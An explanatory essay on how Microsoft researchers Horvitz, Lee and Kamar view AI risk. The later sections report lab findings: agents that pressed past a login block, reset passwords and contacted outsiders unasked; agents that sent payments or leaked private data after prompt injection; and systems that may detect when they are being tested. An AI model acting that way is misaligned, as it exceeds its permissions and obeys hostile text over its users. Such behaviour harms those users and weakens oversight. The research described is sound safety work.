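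### What Horvitz signed in spring 2023

Three public statements on AI appeared within about ten weeks that spring, and they asked for quite different things. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI systems. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it. The prominent signatories include Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz. Horvitz does not seem to have signed it.

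Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich were among nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI who signed a letter about AI. The signatories listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs as concerns. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, or call for a pause. They wanted governments to fund research on large models and "insightfully regulate applications", and companies to give university researchers access to their models. These views were close to what Horvitz had been writing since 2014.

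Horvitz, as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Scott both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, the statement was a single sentence of 22 words and didn't propose a way to reach its goal. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the statement had dropped the "contentious pause business", and that many industry leaders who hadn't signed the first letter signed this one.

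Horvitz's signature may be consistent with his 2015 view that scientists must address even a very small risk, since the 2023 statement gives no probability. But in 2015 he thought bugs and cyberattacks deserved more attention than loss of control, whereas the 2023 statement describes a global priority on a level with nuclear war. He may have raised his ranking of the risk in response to GPT-4, which he had studied first-hand that year as a co-author of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence".

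Smith, who had founded Aether with Horvitz, took a different view a month later, telling Euronews that AI was not an existential risk (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). Smith did want human oversight and international coordination on regulation, so he and Horvitz probably agreed more on policy than on the size of the danger.

### Regulation and biosecurity in 2025

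In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a tax bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Brown and O'Brien (2025) wrote in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* that the clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. Horvitz spoke at an AAAI seminar that June, and a newspaper's mistake has made his remarks easy to misreport.

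Horvitz said in The Guardian's *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* that guidance, reliability and controls are part of advancing the field. "It can speed us up done properly," he said of regulation, and he warned against "bumper stickers" to the contrary. The Guardian first reported that he had said the ban would "hold us back", but corrected this three days later. In the full quotation, "hold us back" is what he imagined opponents of regulation saying.

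Horvitz criticised the reasoning behind the ban but did not, on the published record, oppose the ban itself. Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for it. Fred Humphries, who runs the company's US government affairs, argued against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" in comments to the newspaper. He said Microsoft wanted federal rules for the most advanced models, with some room left for the states. Someone who wanted only federal regulation could agree with both Horvitz and Microsoft. But the ban would have stopped the states even if Congress passed no rules of its own, and Horvitz did not say what he thought of that. In the autumn, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025) described plans to revive the ban through a defence bill or an executive order.

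Horvitz also told the seminar that he was already worried about AI in persuasion and in biological misuse. In October 2025 *Science* published a study of biological misuse, which Horvitz lists on his website as the "Paraphrase project". The researchers examined whether the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen requests would still recognise a dangerous protein after an AI design tool had altered it. Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and others at Microsoft worked with DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and with makers of screening software.

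Before the fix, the software did not reliably catch the altered versions. The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97% of those most likely to work like the originals. The team tested the software on computers and did not make the proteins, so the results measure how well the screening works, not how dangerous the missed designs would be. The partners had repaired the software before publication, which makes this probably Horvitz's most concrete contribution to reducing risk.

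### The narrowing window, 2026

In February 2026 Horvitz told an audience at Stanford that AI would alter the "trajectory of human existence", and that people would not fully understand its effects on society for decades (*Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). A few months later, in "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI", published in *Science*, he and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, argued that decades might be too long to wait for that understanding.

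*When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) argues that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning how the systems work, while people and AI shape each other. A system that is part of someone's daily life can learn that person's preferences and then what lies behind them, such as fear, uncertainty or a need to belong. If its developers have trained it to win engagement or approval, it may make life smoother in ways that gradually wear down the user's curiosity and scepticism.

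The systems then understand people better and better, while people find the systems harder to follow. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, took this as the main point. In a passage that Pettersen quotes, Horvitz and West conclude that people could end up relying on AI they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" unless researchers keep working to make it understandable.

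The part about scepticism helps to explain why the window might close. If the only problem were that research on understanding AI lags behind, people could catch up later. Catching up would be much harder if the same systems had made them less inclined to ask questions.

In their editorial, Horvitz and West argue from trends and possibilities, not from an experiment of their own. The claim about scepticism has some outside support. Pettersen cites work by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, who found in 2025 that people may put less critical effort into a task when they are very confident in a generative AI tool. But the same research indicates that such tools can support reflection in other conditions, and reduced effort on one task does not establish a lasting loss of curiosity.

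The argument is weakest where it moves from not understanding a system to not being able to guide it. People manage many things whose inner workings they don't understand. Pettersen, who is sympathetic to the editorial, argues that a system is intelligible enough in practice if people can question its assumptions, challenge its results and find out who is responsible for them. In 2015 Horvitz himself proposed a monitor that watches a system's behaviour and intervenes, which does not require anyone to understand every calculation inside the system.

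Horvitz and West have a possible reply. Pettersen's summary includes "evaluative contexts" among the things AI systems may become more attentive to. If that means a system can tell when someone is testing it, then watching its behaviour becomes a less reliable way of controlling it, and understanding its internal workings matters more. This makes the argument stronger for future systems than for simple ones in use today. The reply still doesn't explain how anyone would know that the window had closed.

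In the editorial, Horvitz himself warns of a gradual loss of guidance, which is also different from the intelligence explosion he played down in 2009 and 2015. His 2014 memo had mentioned a slower route to loss of control, a "slow, insidious course of refinement", but as something other people speculated about.

He and West have also worked with colleagues including Ece Kamar on a partial remedy called tandem training. A language model shares its work with a weaker model during training, so it does well only if the weaker model can follow what it is doing. Horvitz calls this "a push for interpretability" on his website. The idea is promising, though people may not be able to follow every solution that a weaker model can.

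## What have Peter Lee and Ece Kamar said about AI risk?

Lee and Kamar have written mostly about AI systems that make mistakes, and much less about systems people can't control. Lee's best-known statements are about a chatbot that went wrong in public and about GPT-4 in medicine. Kamar has studied errors that models make with high confidence and, more recently, agents that act on people's behalf. Neither seems to have made a statement of their own about the risk of human extinction, though Horvitz signed one in 2023.

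### Lee's apology for Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team released an experimental chatbot, Tay, on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Lee apologised in a blog post. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, called him the company's head of research.

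Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. Its Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users. In Microsoft's post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the team had built filters, studied how different groups used Tay and stress-tested it. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but a group of users exploited a weakness it had missed, in a coordinated attack. Lee called this a "critical oversight" and accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf. He didn't say what the weakness was, so outsiders can't judge from the post how easily the team could have foreseen it.

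Lee concluded that a company cannot predict every misuse without learning from its mistakes, so developers have to test AI with many people, often in public, and improve it step by step. This advice is sensible for a chatbot whose worst failure is to insult people, but less so for a system whose first serious mistake could do great harm. Lee did not discuss which systems would be too risky to test this way.

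### GPT-4 in medicine

By 2023 Lee was writing about errors much harder to spot than an offensive tweet. That March, he published *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* with Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro in the New England Journal of Medicine. They thought GPT-4 could save doctors time by turning a recorded consultation into a medical note. It could also discuss a difficult case with doctors, and it correctly answered more than 90% of the US medical licensing exam questions the three gave it.

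In the most useful example from Lee and his co-authors, GPT-4 wrote a note on a consultation and included the patient's body-mass index, although nothing in the transcript showed where the figure came from. A doctor skimming the note could easily have accepted the figure, because such a note should include one. They warned that such errors are dangerous in medicine because they are subtle and the chatbot states them convincingly, and they advised people to check its output.

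They also had GPT-4 check the note against the transcript in a separate session, and it found the unsupported figure. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a second copy of a model may well miss the same things as the first. Doctors can check notes themselves, but comparing every line with the transcript takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and if they check less thoroughly they will miss some errors.

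### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The same month, Lee, Kamar and Horvitz posted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" with eleven other Microsoft researchers. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other subjects. They argued that the model could reasonably count as an early but incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at roughly the human level.

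The authors also discussed harms, including confident errors, bias, effects on jobs, and the use of the model to manipulate people. They showed that the early version would help plan a vaccine misinformation campaign. In a short passage near the end of the very long paper, they wrote that giving such models agency and motivation of their own was an important direction for research, and that it would require great care over alignment and safety because the systems could act autonomously and improve themselves. This passage, written with thirteen co-authors, is the closest Lee is known to have come to discussing loss of control.

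Critics objected that outside researchers could not reproduce the tests. OpenAI trained the model further for safety before releasing it, so the public version gave different answers. Cade Metz reported the problem in The New York Times in *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (2023). Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Metz that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The authors had conceded that their approach was subjective and informal.

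The objection is serious for the claim about general intelligence, which rests on examples the authors chose from a system others couldn't examine. It matters much less for the passages on harm, because users of the public version soon found invented facts and bias themselves.

Lee told Metz that he was very sceptical of GPT-4 at first, and that his scepticism turned into frustration, annoyance and perhaps even fear as he tried to work out where its abilities came from. He was describing his surprise at the model, not predicting a catastrophe.

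### Kamar's work on unknown unknowns

Kamar had been working on mistakes that models make with high confidence for years before GPT-4. Researchers call these mistakes "unknown unknowns" because the confidence score gives people no reason to check the answer. Mistakes made with low confidence are "known unknowns," since people can see the low score and know to check.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) illustrates the problem with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a developer trains a model on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in these photos, so the model may learn to rely only on colour. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

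Now suppose the model confidently labels 100 new photos as cats, but 30 of them show white or brown dogs, and someone has time to check 20. If they choose at random, they will find about six of the dogs. Choosing the photos with the lowest confidence scores won't help much, because the model scores white dogs as high as white cats. But suppose software first sorts the photos by visible features and happens to produce four clean groups: white cats, brown cats, white dogs and brown dogs. The person checks one photo from each group, finds two mistakes, and uses the other 16 checks on the two groups of dogs, finding 18 mistakes in all.

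Kamar worked on the method with Himabindu Lakkaraju, then an intern at Microsoft Research, Rich Caruana and Horvitz. It automates this search without needing to see inside the model or its training data. The software first groups items that have similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description that people can read. It then decides which group a person should check next. The value of each check is

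u = m − γc

where m is 1 if the check finds a mistake and 0 if it doesn't, c is the cost of the check, and γ sets how much cost matters. In the image experiment c was 1 and γ was 0.2. At those values, the random search in the example above is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and the guided search 18 − 4 = 14.

Choosing a group is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. The software scores each group by its average value so far, plus a bonus if it has checked only a few items there, which keeps it from dropping a group too early. Each check also removes an item, so old results become less reliable as the group shrinks. To account for this, the software multiplies each old result by the share of items that remain since that check. If a group had eight items left at the time of a check and has four now, that check counts for half.

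The team tested the method on snippets of film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. For three of these, they removed some kinds of example from the training data. For the Amazon test, they trained the model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. The software could get the true labels of 20% of the items the model had confidently put in the class of interest.

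The grouping concentrated the mistakes. Entropy, which here measures how evenly the mistakes are spread across groups, was about 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. The rule for choosing groups did better than all the alternatives on three of the four datasets, but an existing rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photos, the full method also did better than two approaches that had access to the training data.

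These results are good, but the conditions were fairly favourable. The researchers had created most of the gaps themselves, and the method works only if mistakes cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. The method also needs someone who knows the right answer. Anyone can recognise a white dog, but an expert may struggle to say whether a diagnosis or a long piece of software is correct.

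Kamar has connected this work to fairness. In an early interview with Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, she pointed to face recognition that failed on dark-skinned people and speech recognition that worked less well for children and the elderly, because the training data had too few examples of them. She said that fixing such blind spots takes value judgments as well as technical tools. Her role as an adviser to Aether gave her a way to contribute to Microsoft's internal reviews, but Microsoft does not describe her advice.

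### Kamar on agents and human control

After Kamar took over AI Frontiers, her concern shifted from wrong labels to wrong actions. In Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), recorded that January, she compared evaluation to headlights because researchers in a fast-moving field need to see where they are going. She wanted new tests for models and for the larger systems built around them. She also thought that even the best systems were too static and should learn from their users in a "transparent, understandable, and reliable way".

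Those conditions matter because learning from users carries its own risks. In his apology for Tay, Lee wrote that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people. On the panel, Kamar didn't explain how a system would distinguish useful feedback from an attack.

Kamar was more specific about the dangers when she spoke to Tech Brew in December 2024. She said the best agents could reliably do about 30–35% of the tasks her lab gave them, compared with around 85% for a person. Those figures are two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since. As a safety example, she said the user of a travel-booking agent has to be sure it will buy the right ticket. She also asked how agents could prove their identity and what information they should share with one another.

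Kamar called for human oversight of AI agents, saying people should be able to see what an agent is doing, correct it, and accept or reject its actions. She said this control was "paramount" and that agents must not be able to override it. But she said people have to stay in charge "unless these systems reach almost a perfect performance level".

The condition is the weak point in Kamar's position. High average performance doesn't show that the remaining failures are harmless, and her own research was about failures that good scores hide. People also tend to stop watching a system that is nearly always right. Someone worried about loss of control would instead want to keep the strongest checks on the most capable agents.

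### What the lab's own agents did

Kamar's lab had already seen agents try things that nobody had asked for. *Magentic-One* (2024), which she co-wrote, describes a team of agents that could browse the web, read files and write code. A setup error once stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. In a few other cases, they tried to get help from people outside the experiment, for example by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors.

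The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and none of this requires a hostile goal. The most common problem in the lab's analysis of their logs was that they repeated actions that weren't working. Outside limits rather than good intentions kept them out of trouble: their attempts failed because they lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them.

The authors concluded that agents should have the fewest permissions and the most oversight possible. They also wanted agents to recognise which actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and to ask a person before taking them. This is more demanding than Kamar's comments to Tech Brew later that year, because it bases oversight on an action's consequences, however reliable the agent is.

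A year later, in *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in the lab's simulated market, where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. Horvitz advised on the paper, and the authors thanked Kamar for her feedback. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music, and the agent had to find a place that offered both, ask about the details and pay.

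The agents were strongly biased towards the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that reply first, but that range doesn't cover every case. In the least biased case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, an advantage of about 4.5 times. Even so, businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

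Taking the first offer does customers little harm if all the offers are equally good, but another experiment suggests that the agents' choices did harm them. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers ended up worse off by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents accepted poor early offers from irrelevant businesses.

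The team also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, invented happy customers or frightened people about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to an AI system inside text it should read only as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the cheating business. Newer models did better, which suggested that progress might solve much of the problem.

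### The 2026 results

The lab's next experiments made that hope look premature. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes how researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents talked and traded on behalf of real people. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in the group, collecting private data from each, and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. A later article by the lab puts the number of agents in this test at more than 100, but the original report's figure of six is probably right. In that report, "over 100" is the number of calls the agents made to their language models. A small fraction of the platform's agents became more cautious, which limited how far attacks spread.

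Kamar co-wrote that later article. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used about 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate roughly 30,000 negotiating tactics, many of them absurd. They tried these on agents trading coffee beans in a simple market, where a buyer and a seller could both profit from any price within a known range. In 1,000 normal negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1, every deal fell within that range. When the buyer used the strange tactics, the seller sometimes agreed to sell at a loss.

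Huang and colleagues think safety training is the reason. Developers teach models to resist tricks that work on people, so tricks too silly to fool a person rarely appear in the training data. This is only a hypothesis, but the gap it describes closely resembles the one in Kamar's earlier work, where a model failed on the kind of dog its trainers had left out. Unlike in that work, an opponent can now search for the gap deliberately.

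The lab's most recent result comes from *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests whether agents serve their users well when they arrange meetings and negotiate purchases. Microsoft credits the benchmark, which the May article had described as upcoming, to AI Frontiers. It scores both how much value the agent secures and how carefully it goes about the task. Leading models usually completed the task but often accepted a poor time or a bad price, even without an opponent using strange tactics. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but did not solve the problem.

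### How Lee and Kamar differ

Lee has said less about risk in recent years. When GeekWire asked him in 2024 about the main technical hurdles for AI, he named scientific models, agents and running huge data centres. On agents, he talked about autonomy, planning and teamwork, but not safety. In a review of its year, Microsoft Research (2025) quoted him as saying that the true value of AI hadn't yet been invented, but that "we are in a race" to build the infrastructure to deliver it to the whole world. He was answering a question about technology in the first case and talking about deployment in the second, so neither remark shows that he thinks the risks are small.

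We found no statement of Lee's own on extinction or loss of control. He has given many talks and interviews, so one may exist, but the subject isn't prominent in what he has published.

The harms Lee describes come from people who abuse a system or from users who believe a false answer. He expects developers to learn from failures and doctors to check the output. Kamar emphasizes design more. She wants developers to look for blind spots before users run into them, and to build agents that people can understand and correct. Her approach is probably better suited to agents, because checking the output does little good if an agent has already acted on it, for example by sending money.

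Neither Lee nor Kamar says much about what governments should do, though Horvitz has been more outspoken on the subject. They also don't discuss in these statements whether companies should ever hold back a more capable system. Kamar comes closer than Lee to discussing loss of control, since she insists on a human veto and her lab has recorded agents working around obstacles, but she treats this mainly as a reliability problem. She has not publicly addressed what would happen if a very capable agent understood the veto and tried to avoid it.
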